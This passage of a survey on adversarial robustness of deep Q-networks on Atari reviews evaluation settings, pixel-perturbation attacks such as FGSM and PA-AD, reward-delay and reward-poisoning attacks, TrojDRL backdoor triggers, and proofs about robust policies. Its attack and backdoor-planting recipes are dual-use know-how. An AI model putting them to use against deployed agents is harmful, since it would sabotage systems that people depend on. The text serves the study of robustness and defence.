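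Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions to add randomness throughout the game. On each frame, there is an independent 25% chance that the previous action repeats. With a frame skip of four, a new action starts at least one frame late a quarter of the time, and about once in 256 decisions it doesn't start at all. Sticky actions may also affect robustness directly, because an agent that trains with them practices recovering from moves it did not choose.

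**Time limits and lives.** Mnih and colleagues stopped test games after five minutes, while many later studies allow 30. An agent that scores at a steady rate earns six times as many points under the longer limit. An agent under attack may lose all its lives in the first minute and score the same under either limit, so the longer limit makes the same attack on the same network look more damaging. Scores in Bank Heist and Road Runner also depend on whether an episode lasts for one life or the whole game. This choice doesn't affect Freeway or Pong, which have no lives.

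A wrapper is a layer of software between the emulator and the agent. It shrinks and stacks the frames, repeats actions and clips rewards, and it often enforces the other rules too. Two wrappers can give the agent different inputs from the same game, so a network trained with one may play badly with another. Wrappers can also change what a perturbation budget allows. With a budget of 1/255 per pixel, an attacker can alter four times as many numbers if the wrapper stacks four frames instead of passing one.

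Li and colleagues ran into this problem with WocaR-DQN. Its official code uses a different wrapper from SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, so they could not directly compare its published scores with the others. They replicated the method in their own setting, and in 2025 they thanked Yongyuan Liang, who led the original WocaR work, for help with the experiments. Replication makes the comparison fairer, but any shortfall in WocaR-DQN's results could come from the method or from their version of it.

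Two training runs of the same method, started from different random seeds, can produce agents of different quality. Playing more test games with one agent doesn't measure this variation. The main Atari results in Li and colleagues' papers are averages over 50 games, while their training curves cover five seeds. For the MuJoCo tasks, they trained 17 agents and reported the middle result because of "the high variance in RL training".

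Atari results vary between runs too. The 2025 paper has two sets of results for CAR-DQN on Road Runner under what appear to be the same settings. The action certification rate, the share of frames on which a proof guarantees the agent's choice, is 76.0% in one set and 94.7% in the other. A difference of a few points between two methods could easily come from the choice of training run.

### Objections to Atari as a test of robustness

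Four games are a narrow sample, and one of them, Pong, can't show which current defence is best at the standard attack budget of 1/255. In Li and colleagues' comparison, every robustly trained agent scores the maximum of 21 in Pong, with or without an attack of that size. Pong can still distinguish these agents from unprotected ones, and larger budgets reveal differences between the defences.

A harder problem is that determinism leaves two possible explanations for a collapse in score under attack. The network may be very sensitive to small changes in its input, or it may have learned a routine that works only if nothing interrupts it, such as the Pong kill shot, which relies on the computer opponent's predictable movements. If the agent depends on such a routine, a single changed action could put it in a position it has rarely encountered, and it might lose even if the attacker did nothing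 more. To separate these explanations, a researcher could force the agent to take as many wrong actions as the attack caused, without altering the picture, and compare the scores.

The perturbation budget also lacks a clear physical meaning. One grey level is a natural unit for a computer, but it doesn't correspond to any particular fault or attack outside the laboratory. Schott and colleagues say that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on pixel changes reflect realistic sensor noise. That may be true of a camera, but an emulator has no sensor and passes on exact colours. The attacker in these experiments alters the picture after the program has turned it grey and shrunk it. Since the console can display only 128 colours, the result is usually a picture that no Atari game could produce.

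The budgets used in robot simulators can be just as hard to interpret. Li and colleagues use 0.05 for one MuJoCo task, 0.075 for another and 0.15 for the other two. Changes to an environment's dynamics are easier to relate to the world, because researchers can set a separate limit for each property, such as a range of friction or mass. Researchers can also limit an attack by its effect on the task. Schott and colleagues describe "reward-preserving" attacks, which some of them introduced in 2026. These attacks must keep a set share of the original reward achievable, so the agent can always partly solve the task.

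### Newer benchmark tools

Wu and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a unified evaluation standard. Most studies use their own settings and a few attacks, and pay little attention to safety constraints, computing requirements or how quickly the agent must respond.

Robustness research is further ahead for image classifiers than for reinforcement learning. RobustBench, from 2021, provides trained models and a standard way to test them. AttackBench, from 2025, compares gradient attacks under the same limit on forward and backward passes, so an attack can't rank higher just by using more computation. Neither benchmark supports reinforcement learning.

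Schott and colleagues describe two newer tools for testing robustness. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, from 2024, adds adversarial changes and other uncertainties to MuJoCo tasks, which have continuous actions that an ordinary DQN can't handle. Robust-Gymnasium, from 2025, covers disruptions to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics in one framework. Schott and colleagues consider both promising but new, with few users so far, and suggest that a similar benchmark for reinforcement learning could be modeled on RobustBench.

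## Attack experiments: altered screens and tampered training

In the simplest attack experiment, a trained agent plays a game while a second program alters each screen before the network receives it. The first such experiments on DQN used a method from research on image classifiers. Later attacks alter fewer frames or pixels, or use more carefully chosen alterations. Other experiments interfere with training, so that the agent learns to play badly or to respond to a hidden signal.

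### The fast gradient sign method on a Q-network

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back. It computes how a loss J would change with the brightness of each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. For an image classifier, J measures how far the output is from the correct label. A game screen has no correct label, so *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a well-trained agent's preferred action is the right one. The loss J is then −log p, where p is the probability that the agent takes that action.

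With DQN this runs into a problem. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so p is 1. A slight change to one pixel almost never alters the choice, which leaves p at exactly 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues got around this by passing the action values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly:

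p(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ_b exp Q(b)

If the only actions are "up", with a value of 0.70, and "down", with a value of 0.66, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A small change in either value shifts both probabilities a little. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

Writing a* for the preferred action, the gradient of this loss is

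∇ₓJ = Σ_a p(a) [ ∇ₓQ(a) − ∇ₓQ(a*) ]

Following it raises the other actions' values relative to that of a*, with most weight on the actions whose values were already close to a*'s. Any effect that is the same for all actions cancels out.

An invented example shows how much a small budget can do. Suppose the agent prefers "up" to "down" by 0.04, and the input has 28,224 values. Suppose also that the gradient of this gap has a mean absolute size of 0.001 per pixel. With a budget of 1/255, one pixel can move the gap by only about 0.000004. But FGSM shifts every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up:

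28,224 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.11

The gap goes from 0.04 to about −0.07, and the agent moves down. Random shifts would typically change the gap by less than 0.001. The calculation assumes the network behaves like a weighted sum near this input, and it ignores pixels that can't move any further because they are already fully black or white.

### Attacks on every frame

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained agents with DQN and with two methods that learn a policy directly, A3C and TRPO. All the agents used the small network from the 2013 version of DQN and received a stack of four frames.

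The attacks use three norms, scaled so that the same ε allows changes of comparable size. The ℓ∞ attack shifts every input value by ε. The ℓ2 attack makes larger shifts where the gradient is larger, while keeping the overall straight-line distance the same. The ℓ1 attack limits the sum of all the changes to 28,224 × ε and changes the values with the largest gradients as much as possible. With ε = 0.001, that is enough to turn about 28 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the ℓ1 attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

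In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A change of that size is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the altered picture to the usual 256 levels would restore the original. The attacker must therefore change the pixel values after the program has rescaled them to between 0 and 1. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most, but a person could notice it because it changes a few pixels by a lot.

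DQN was often the most affected of the three, especially by ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, possibly because it always takes its top-ranked action, while the A3C and TRPO agents choose partly at random. The amount of training may also have contributed. The A3C and TRPO agents each trained for 200 million steps, while the DQN agents trained for two days, which probably meant far fewer steps on the hardware of the time.

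The experiment was also too small to rank the algorithms reliably. Huang and colleagues trained five networks for each game and algorithm, but tested only those that scored within 80% of the best, and never more than three. For A3C on Seaquest, only one qualified. Each reported return is an average over ten games. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) used a different attack and also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of its five games, with Pong the exception. The large drops in score are much better established than the order of the algorithms.

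### Attacks without the target's weights

An attacker who can't read the target's weights can train a separate network on the same task, compute perturbations that mislead it, and apply them to the target's input. This works when the perturbations transfer, meaning they also mislead the target.

Huang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and between networks trained with different algorithms. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target, but perturbations from a different algorithm still lowered the return significantly in most games, especially with larger budgets. The ℓ1 attacks transferred best, doing nearly as much harm across algorithms as with the target's own weights for most combinations of game and algorithm. A false ball probably misleads any network that tracks the ball, whereas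 a faint pattern across the whole screen may depend more on one network's exact weights.

These black-box attackers still had the advantage of training in the same simulator as the target, and every network had the same layers and received the same kind of input. The results don't show whether perturbations transfer between networks of different designs.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested at several points in training whether perturbations that changed one DQN's action also affected a second DQN. More than 70% did. But the second network had trained on the first one's replay memory, which probably made the two more alike than independently trained agents would be.

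### Fewer frames

An attack on every frame wastes most of its effort, because a wrong move often costs nothing, and each altered frame is another chance for somebody to notice. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action. Their measure of preference for a DQN is

c(s) = maxₐ p(a) − minₐ p(a)

where p again comes from a softmax of the action values. The attacker alters the frame only if c is at least some threshold β. In the Pong plot by Mnih and colleagues, "up" and "down" both have values of about 0.7 while the ball is far off, so c is close to 0 if these are the only actions. When the ball is near and "down" has fallen to −0.9, the two probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17, and c is 0.66.

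At the chosen moments, Lin and colleagues used a slower method than FGSM to find a small change that makes the agent take its least preferred action. They changed no pixel by more than 0.007, or just under two grey levels. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the predicted value of the state to decide when to attack. Their A3C agent for Pong predicts a high value when it is close to scoring, and they altered frames only when the prediction exceeded 1.4, which was about 120 frames per game. Altering every tenth frame regardless of the situation changed about 125 frames per game but did far less harm.

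In another experiment, computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and leaving it in place in between was as effective as computing one for every frame, so an attacker can avoid most of the computation.

Pong's six actions produce only three different movements, so Kos and Song also checked whether a changed action meant a changed movement. They altered one frame by varying amounts in two directions, one adversarial and one random, and mapped which action their agent chose. The map was a patchwork in which small steps led to different actions. It was still a patchwork after they merged the actions that produce the same movement, so small changes to this frame also changed how the agent moved.

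### Fewer pixels

Attackers can also restrict themselves to changing a few pixels. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this with an attacker that had no access to the weights and could only submit images and read the resulting action probabilities, which for DQN came from a softmax. A genetic algorithm searched for pixel positions and brightness values that made another action score higher than the original one, repeatedly combining and altering the most promising candidates. It could use up to 400 queries per frame.

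The attacker chose frames by the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when the agent is confident. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the game, cut a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. Breakout gives the player five lives, so the attacker needed little more than one wrong move per life.

The chosen pixel could take any brightness, so the change could far exceed the usual ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The attacker also needed the probability of every action, which is more than a person could learn by watching the agent play.

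DQN wasn't always the most vulnerable agent in these tests. In Space Invaders, an A2C agent scored higher than DQN without an attack, but its score fell faster as the number of altered pixels rose.

### Choosing the most harmful action

Huang and colleagues used FGSM only to stop the agent from taking its preferred action. But some wrong actions are much worse than others, and a DQN's action values indicate which. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues used these values to push the agent towards the lowest-valued action.

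Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, states the aim more generally. For each state, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

Σ_a π(a | s + δ) Q(s, a)

Here π(a | s + δ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it receives the altered screen. The Q-value still refers to the true state s. Wang also proved that if the policy is optimal and its probabilities are a softmax of the action values, the attacker can find the same perturbation from the policy alone. This matters for agents such as those trained with PPO, which don't output action values.

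Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, compared several attacks on DQN agents. In Road Runner, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0005, pushing the agent towards its lowest-valued action cut the average score from 46,278 to 5,765, while pushing it away from its preferred action cut the score to 17,012. In the other six games, however, the second attack did more damage. Perturbations this small can probably often stop the best action from ranking first, but not raise the worst one above all the others.

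Q-values are also a flawed measure of harm because they assume that the agent plays well afterwards, which an agent under continuous attack won't do. The action with the lowest value may be a mistake from which the agent could easily recover, while an action with a higher value may lead to a position where the next altered screen is fatal.

### Attackers that plan and learn

The enchanting attack, introduced by Lin and colleagues, tries to lead the agent to a chosen screen by planning several steps ahead. They trained a separate network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the chosen screen, and samples again around those. It then alters the current screen so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after every step.

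The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the goal was less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

Sun and colleagues instead let the attacker learn from experience. Reducing a fixed agent's score is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. An earlier attack called SA-RL trained the attacker on this problem directly, so it had to learn how to change every pixel, which is very hard when the input is a whole screen.

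Their method, PA-AD, splits the task between a director, which learns which action the agent should take next, and an actor, which uses the network's gradients to find a perturbation that makes the agent take it. Against a DQN playing Pong, the director chooses among six actions instead of all possible pictures. Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director, paired with an actor that solves its part exactly, gives the strongest attack within the budget. In practice, neither part is guaranteed to find its best solution.

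The table gives average scores over 1,000 games for the undefended DQNs. "Random" is a random perturbation within the same budget, "away from best" pushes the agent away from its preferred action, and "towards worst" pushes it towards the action it values least.

| Game | ℓ∞ budget | No attack | Random | Away from best | Towards worst | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
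| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |

The agent's score was lowest under PA-AD in every game. In Pong, PA-AD turned perfect wins into 21–0 losses by changing pixels by about a twentieth of one grey level. Its advantage varies, though, and in Seaquest the score was 2,304 under PA-AD and nearly the same, 2,337, under a version of the "away from best" attack with a better optimizer.

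An attack this strong requires the attacker to know the network's weights, observe the rewards and practise against the agent for many games. It therefore suits a developer testing an agent better than it suits an outsider.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned attacker that computes each perturbation from earlier states, actions and perturbations, and tests it on six Atari games. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the attacker is a DQN trained against an agent with fixed weights.

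### Policy induction during training

Behzadan and Munir also attacked a DQN while it was learning, to teach it a policy of the attacker's choice. Their attacker could observe the screens, actions and rewards. It could change the pixels, but not the score or the network's weights. It also knew the reward function and roughly how often the program copied the weights to the target network.

The attacker first trains a network on the same game with the rewards reversed, so that it learns to lose. Because the attacker can't read the agent's weights, it also trains a replica of the agent's network on the same experience. At each step, it finds the action the losing network would choose for the coming screen and uses the replica to compute pixel changes that should make the agent choose that action too. The agent acts on the altered screen, and the program also stores it in the replay memory, where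 it distorts the highest next-state value and therefore the training target.

The attacked agent soon scored lower than a normally trained agent and kept losing for the rest of the experiment. The experiment used a Pong clone written in Python, not the Atari version. Even without an attack, an agent trained for the usual 1.5 million iterations won only 51% of the time against a simple computer opponent.

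The attacker remained active throughout, so the scores reflect both the effect of bad training and the effect of false screens during play. Separating the two would require removing the attacker and measuring how well the agent then played. Wang mentions later work in which Behzadan and Munir found that DQNs could recover from interrupted attacks during training.

### Poisoned rewards

Reward poisoning changes what the agent learns from the screens without altering the screens themselves. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can change when a reward arrives but not its size. It assumes that the attacker has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs, and can read the agent's memory, including its network.

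In one experiment on tampered training, agents that combined Double DQN with a dueling network trained on Atari Pong and Breakout. The attacker could delay each reward by up to eight steps, release rewards in a different order or drop them. Learning failed completely, with scores near −21 in Pong and near zero in Breakout. Releasing the stored rewards at random or delaying all of them by eight steps worked about as well as more sophisticated strategies. Agents that had already learned to play also lost their skill when they kept training under the attack.

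Such a short delay probably matters because Q-learning passes a reward's value back through earlier states, which should show that the reward is coming. Just before a point, the screen shows which player is going to miss. Several steps later the ball is back in play, and the last four frames may no longer show who won the previous point, so a reward that arrives then can look random.

Sarkar and colleagues then added time stamps as a simple defence, so the learner could reject rewards that arrived out of order. The attacker could still delay or drop rewards, and the Pong agent still ended near −20.

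The researchers also tried to teach the agent to stand still in states where a good agent would move. A trained attacker and a simple rule each did this clearly better than random reshuffling of the rewards. The rule released the largest stored reward when the agent preferred to stand still and the smallest when it did not.

Other reward attacks assume that the attacker can change the reward values. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022), the attacker observes each state, action and reward but knows neither the learning algorithm nor the rules by which the environment changes. It alters rewards on a small share of steps, in a consistent way that amounts to a different scoring system, so an agent that learns well learns to pursue the wrong goal. The attack lowered the performance of several algorithms, including DQN, in most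 tests, but those tests used simple control problems and simulated robots. The DQN test in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also used a simple task, balancing a pole. Neither experiment shows how many rewards an attacker would need to change on Atari.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a trained-in response to a hidden trigger. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents for six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in the top left corner of the latest frame. The agents used an actor-critic method rather than DQN, learning both a policy and a state value.

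The study considered two levels of access. A strong attacker runs the training, for example as a company that trains agents for others, and can change the screens, actions and rewards. A weak attacker controls only the environment and can change the screens and rewards but not the agent's actions. Neither can change the network's design or the learning algorithm.

The attacker links the patch to a chosen action by adding the patch to a few screens during training and setting the reward on those screens to +1 if the agent takes the chosen action and −1 if it doesn't. A strong attacker also forces the chosen action on half of these screens and some other action on the rest, so that the agent experiences both outcomes. After 20,000 of 80 million training screens (0.025%) were altered, the trained agents took the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

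Kiourti and colleagues also trained agents to act at random when the patch appeared, which took more altered screens. For Breakout, they measured how many screens passed on average before the agent lost a life, starting from a random point in the game:

| Breakout agent | Patch on every screen | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, one chosen action | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, one chosen action | 26 | 621 |
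| Attacker who trains in random actions | 20 | 741 |
| Normal training | 723 | 613 |

About 20 screens pass between returns of the ball, so the agents with a backdoor usually missed almost at once when the patch was present. Without the patch, they lasted about as long as the normal agent, given how widely the counts varied.

Detection methods designed for image classifiers only partly worked. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that forces a given output, recovered something close to the real patch for an agent trained to take one chosen action, but failed for the agent that acted at random. Another method looks for separate clusters in the network's last layer, but there were too few altered screens to form one.

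These results show that actor-critic agents on Atari are vulnerable to backdoors. They suggest that DQN could be vulnerable too, but its replay memory and different training targets could make a backdoor easier or harder to plant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme that followed up this work, describes mixed results when its team went on to try more complex backdoors outside Atari.

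### Weaknesses and the likelihood of an attack

If an agent that normally wins 21–0 loses because of changes within a stated limit, it isn't robust within that limit, however artificial the attacker. A failed attack proves much less. Sun and colleagues' Pong agent still scored 20 out of 21 under the SA-RL attack, so anyone who had tried only that attack might have concluded that the agent was safe. PA-AD lowered the same agent's score to −21 within the same limit.

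Experimenters search for the most harmful changes they can find, so an agent's score under attack doesn't predict how well it would do in use. In Sun and colleagues' tests, random perturbations of the same size had no effect on Pong and hardly any on Road Runner. At these sizes, an agent is unlikely to encounter a harmful perturbation by accident. A deliberate attack requires someone with both access and a reason to attack, and the experimenters assume the access.

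Many attacks on screens make the strong assumption that the attacker can alter the input the agent receives. Somebody who can insert changes smaller than one grey level may also be able to change the agent's actions directly, which would be simpler. Larger changes could in principle come from outside the computer. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might mislead a self-driving car, but their experiments altered only numbers in a simulator.

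The researchers describe more specific routes for attacks on training. Kiourti and colleagues point to hired trainers and downloaded networks, Sarkar and colleagues to weak security in widely used robot software, and Xu and colleagues to people who give dishonest feedback when their ratings serve as the reward. Each route is plausible, but the experiments assume the attacker already has access, so they provide no estimate of how often attackers would gain it.

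## What can be proved about a Q-network under attack

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A proof can cover every perturbation within a budget, including those that no existing attack would find. Some proofs concern what any agent can achieve when its observations may be false. Others certify a particular network, guaranteeing a single action or the score of a whole game.

### A decision process with false observations

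*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary decision process plus, for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the agent instead. The agent acts on what it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on Atari, B(s) contains every picture that differs from the true screen by at most one grey level at each pixel.

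Suppose the agent's policy π is fixed. Its value under the strongest attacker then satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here o is the observation the attacker picks, and the average E is over what follows from taking action a in the true state s. The equation takes a minimum over the attacker's options, where Q-learning takes a maximum over the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is a contraction, which means that each time it is applied, from any starting guess, the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.99, about 690 rounds cut the error by a factor of at least 1,000.

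A fixed agent always has a strongest attacker, which never needs to act at random. Computing this attacker exactly is infeasible on Atari, because each round of the calculation has to cover every screen and every allowed perturbation of it. Methods such as SA-RL and PA-AD instead train an attacker to approximate the strongest one.

### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues showed that finding the best agent is harder, using an example with three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can make any state look like any other to the agent.

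Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1 and then stays in state 2 forever. With γ = 0.99 this is worth 100 from state 1, and staying put is worth 100 from states 2 and 3. An attacker can reduce all three values to zero by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is anywhere else. The agent then makes the wrong choice every time. The same trick works against any deterministic policy that stays in some states and moves on in others, which leaves only two deterministic policies that earn anything:

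| Policy, under the strongest attacker | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so the attacker cannot influence its actions. No deterministic policy does at least as well as this one from every state. In an ordinary decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

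The example also has no optimal policy, meaning one that is at least as good as every other from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, so it would have to stay whenever it was shown either state. It would also have to stay when shown state 1, because otherwise the attacker could show it state 1 to make it move. The only policy that meets these conditions is "always stay", which earns nothing from state 1, where the coin-tosser earns 50.

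This result depends on how strictly one defines "optimal". "Always stay" averages 66.7 over the three starting states, more than the coin-tossing policy. If we fixed how often each starting state occurs, we could rank all policies by their averages, and in a process with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy would have the highest average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual definition of optimality probably doesn't suit SA-MDPs.

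They also suggest considering policies with memory, and in this example memory defeats the attacker. Suppose the agent stays once and checks its reward. If it earned 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and can keep staying, whatever the attacker shows it. If it earned 0, it is in state 1, so it moves on once and then stays forever. This policy earns 100 when it starts in state 2 or 3 and 99 when it starts in state 1. It needs to receive its true rewards during play, which a trained DQN does not use. A 2024 method by Sun and Zheng, which Li and colleagues mention, also tries to infer the true state behind a doubtful observation.

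### How much return an attacker can take away

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from an attack. It uses the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. Let D be the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state, and Rmax the size of the largest reward. Then

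lost return ≤ α D, where α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] Rmax

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. A DQN always takes its highest-valued action, so D is 1 if one perturbation can change its action in even one state, including a state that never comes up in play. The loss is then at most 19,802. This bound is true but useless, because the discounted return always lies between −100 and 100 and no attacker can reduce it by more than 200.

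The constant is so large because it allows for a wrong action on each of roughly 100 steps, with each wrong action reducing reward for roughly another 100 steps. For an agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01, which means that no perturbation can shift the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

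An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound, which uses the average distance over the states the agent visits instead of the largest distance in any state. If an attacker could change a DQN's action in one of every 1,000 visited states, this bound would limit the loss to about 20. That could be useful for an agent that is already nearly robust, but not for an undefended DQN.

The bound has been more useful as a guide to training. It shows that an agent loses nothing if its actions stay the same, even if its action values change, so training should penalize changes in the choice of action. Zhang and colleagues built SA-DQN on this idea. For each screen in a batch, they look for the perturbation that most raises another action's value relative to the preferred action's, and they add a penalty unless the preferred action's value stays higher by at least a small margin.

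### When the ordinary best policy is also robust

The attacker in the three-state example can make a state where the agent should move on look exactly like one where it should stay. Li and colleagues argue that real attacks on observations rarely do this. In their intrinsic state-adversarial process, the attacker may use only pictures in B(s) for which the best action is the same as in s, judged by the exact action values Q⋆ rather than the network's estimates. In the example, such an attacker could only swap states 2 and 3, which does no harm.

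Li and colleagues proved that under this restriction an optimal robust policy exists, is deterministic, and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. This is because an agent that acts on exact values takes the same action for the altered picture as for the true one, so it earns as much as it would without an attacker, which is the most any policy can earn. In their 2024 paper, they stated the restriction as an assumption about the task. In the 2025 paper, they made it part of the definition of the process and added a theorem about how rarely the restriction matters.

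According to this theorem, the restriction matters only within a distance ε of states where two actions tie for best or where the true values jump in a way that changes the best action. Li and colleagues consider these exceptions negligible in complex tasks, with a volume that shrinks roughly as εᵈ when the input has d values.

That estimate looks too optimistic. It would be right for a few isolated points, but the border between inputs where "up" is best and inputs where "down" is best is usually a surface, and the layer around a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε. When the input has thousands of values, even a thin layer can contain most of the space. For example, suppose the best action depends on whether a picture's average brightness is above one half. If the picture has 7,056 pixels, each with a brightness drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average will usually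 be so close to one half that shifting every pixel by 1/255 could push about three quarters of such pictures across the border.

However, Atari screens are nothing like random pictures, and a change of one grey level can't hide or move the Pong ball, which makes the restriction more plausible. Most altered screens never occur in the game, so strictly they have no true action values. For Atari, the restriction therefore means that the altered picture still shows which state the game is in. That seems right for a budget of 1/255.

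Ties are also common in Pong, where "up" and "up with fire" should be equally good on almost every screen. This makes the theorem weaker evidence that exceptions are rare, but switching between equally good actions doesn't lower the agent's expected score.

### Whether robustness must cost clean return

If the restriction holds, an agent can in principle become robust without giving up any clean return. Li and colleagues found support for this in training: the scores of their CAR-DQN agents with and without an attack rose together and were nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues found that robust training even improved the clean return on some robot tasks, including a simulated humanoid.

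The case for a trade-off is strongest when the perturbation destroys information that the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds its position by GPS and must drive past a wall. If the GPS error can exceed the gap between the car and the wall, the shortest route is unsafe. A careful driver would keep further from the wall and take longer, even when the GPS was accurate. In such cases the best action depends on details that the attacker can hide, as in the three-state example.

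Some robust agents lose clean return on Atari, including Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN in Freeway. When pixels change by at most one grey level, the picture still contains everything the agent needs, so the loss probably comes from the training method or the limits of the network. Li and colleagues attribute it to training penalties that conflict with the ordinary objective. But their theorem is about exact action values, and a network of fixed size with a fixed amount of training may still have to give up some accuracy for stability.

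### Average error and largest error

Even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust, DQNs trained to approach it are very fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to DQN minimizing an average error, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong on inputs that an attacker can produce.

For example, suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true values of two actions are 1 and 0 everywhere. A network gets both right except in 100 narrow spikes, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart, where it estimates the better action's value as −1. The spikes cover a thousandth of the line, so the average error in that action's value is only 0.002, and the agent plays correctly 99.9% of the time. But every state is within 0.01 of a spike, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can always make the agent choose wrongly. The largest error, which is 2, reveals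 the problem. If every estimate were off by less than 0.5, the better action would always rank first.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. In a certain decision process, a value function can have an arbitrarily small average error and still be vulnerable in every state. The same is true for root-mean-square error and similar measures. But if the largest error is small enough, only states near the border between two best actions remain vulnerable.

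A learner doesn't know the true action values, so it can't measure how far off its estimates are. But it can estimate the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If the size of this error is at most b for every state and action, then no action value is off by more than b/(1 − γ), or 100b for γ = 0.99. A small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.70 and 0.66. The bound guarantees that the network ranks them correctly only if the Bellman error is below 0.0002 everywhere, which keeps each estimate less than 0.02 from its true value.

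The theorem shows that a network can have a small average error and still be fragile, but not that training tends to produce such networks. CAR-DQN, the training method Li and colleagues derived from the argument, also makes two changes at once. It uses the altered screen on which the estimate is furthest from the target for each transition, and it gives more weight to transitions with large errors.

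Their ablation in Road Runner helps separate the effects of these changes. An agent trained on the ordinary average error scored 0 under attack, and one that used the worst altered screen but weighted all transitions equally scored 36,760. Extra weight on large errors raised this to 48,230, while training only on the largest error in each batch gave 24,540. Most of the protection therefore came from training on altered screens. Choosing the worst altered screen also minimizes a maximum, but only over the pictures near each true screen.

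### Interval bounds and the action certification rate

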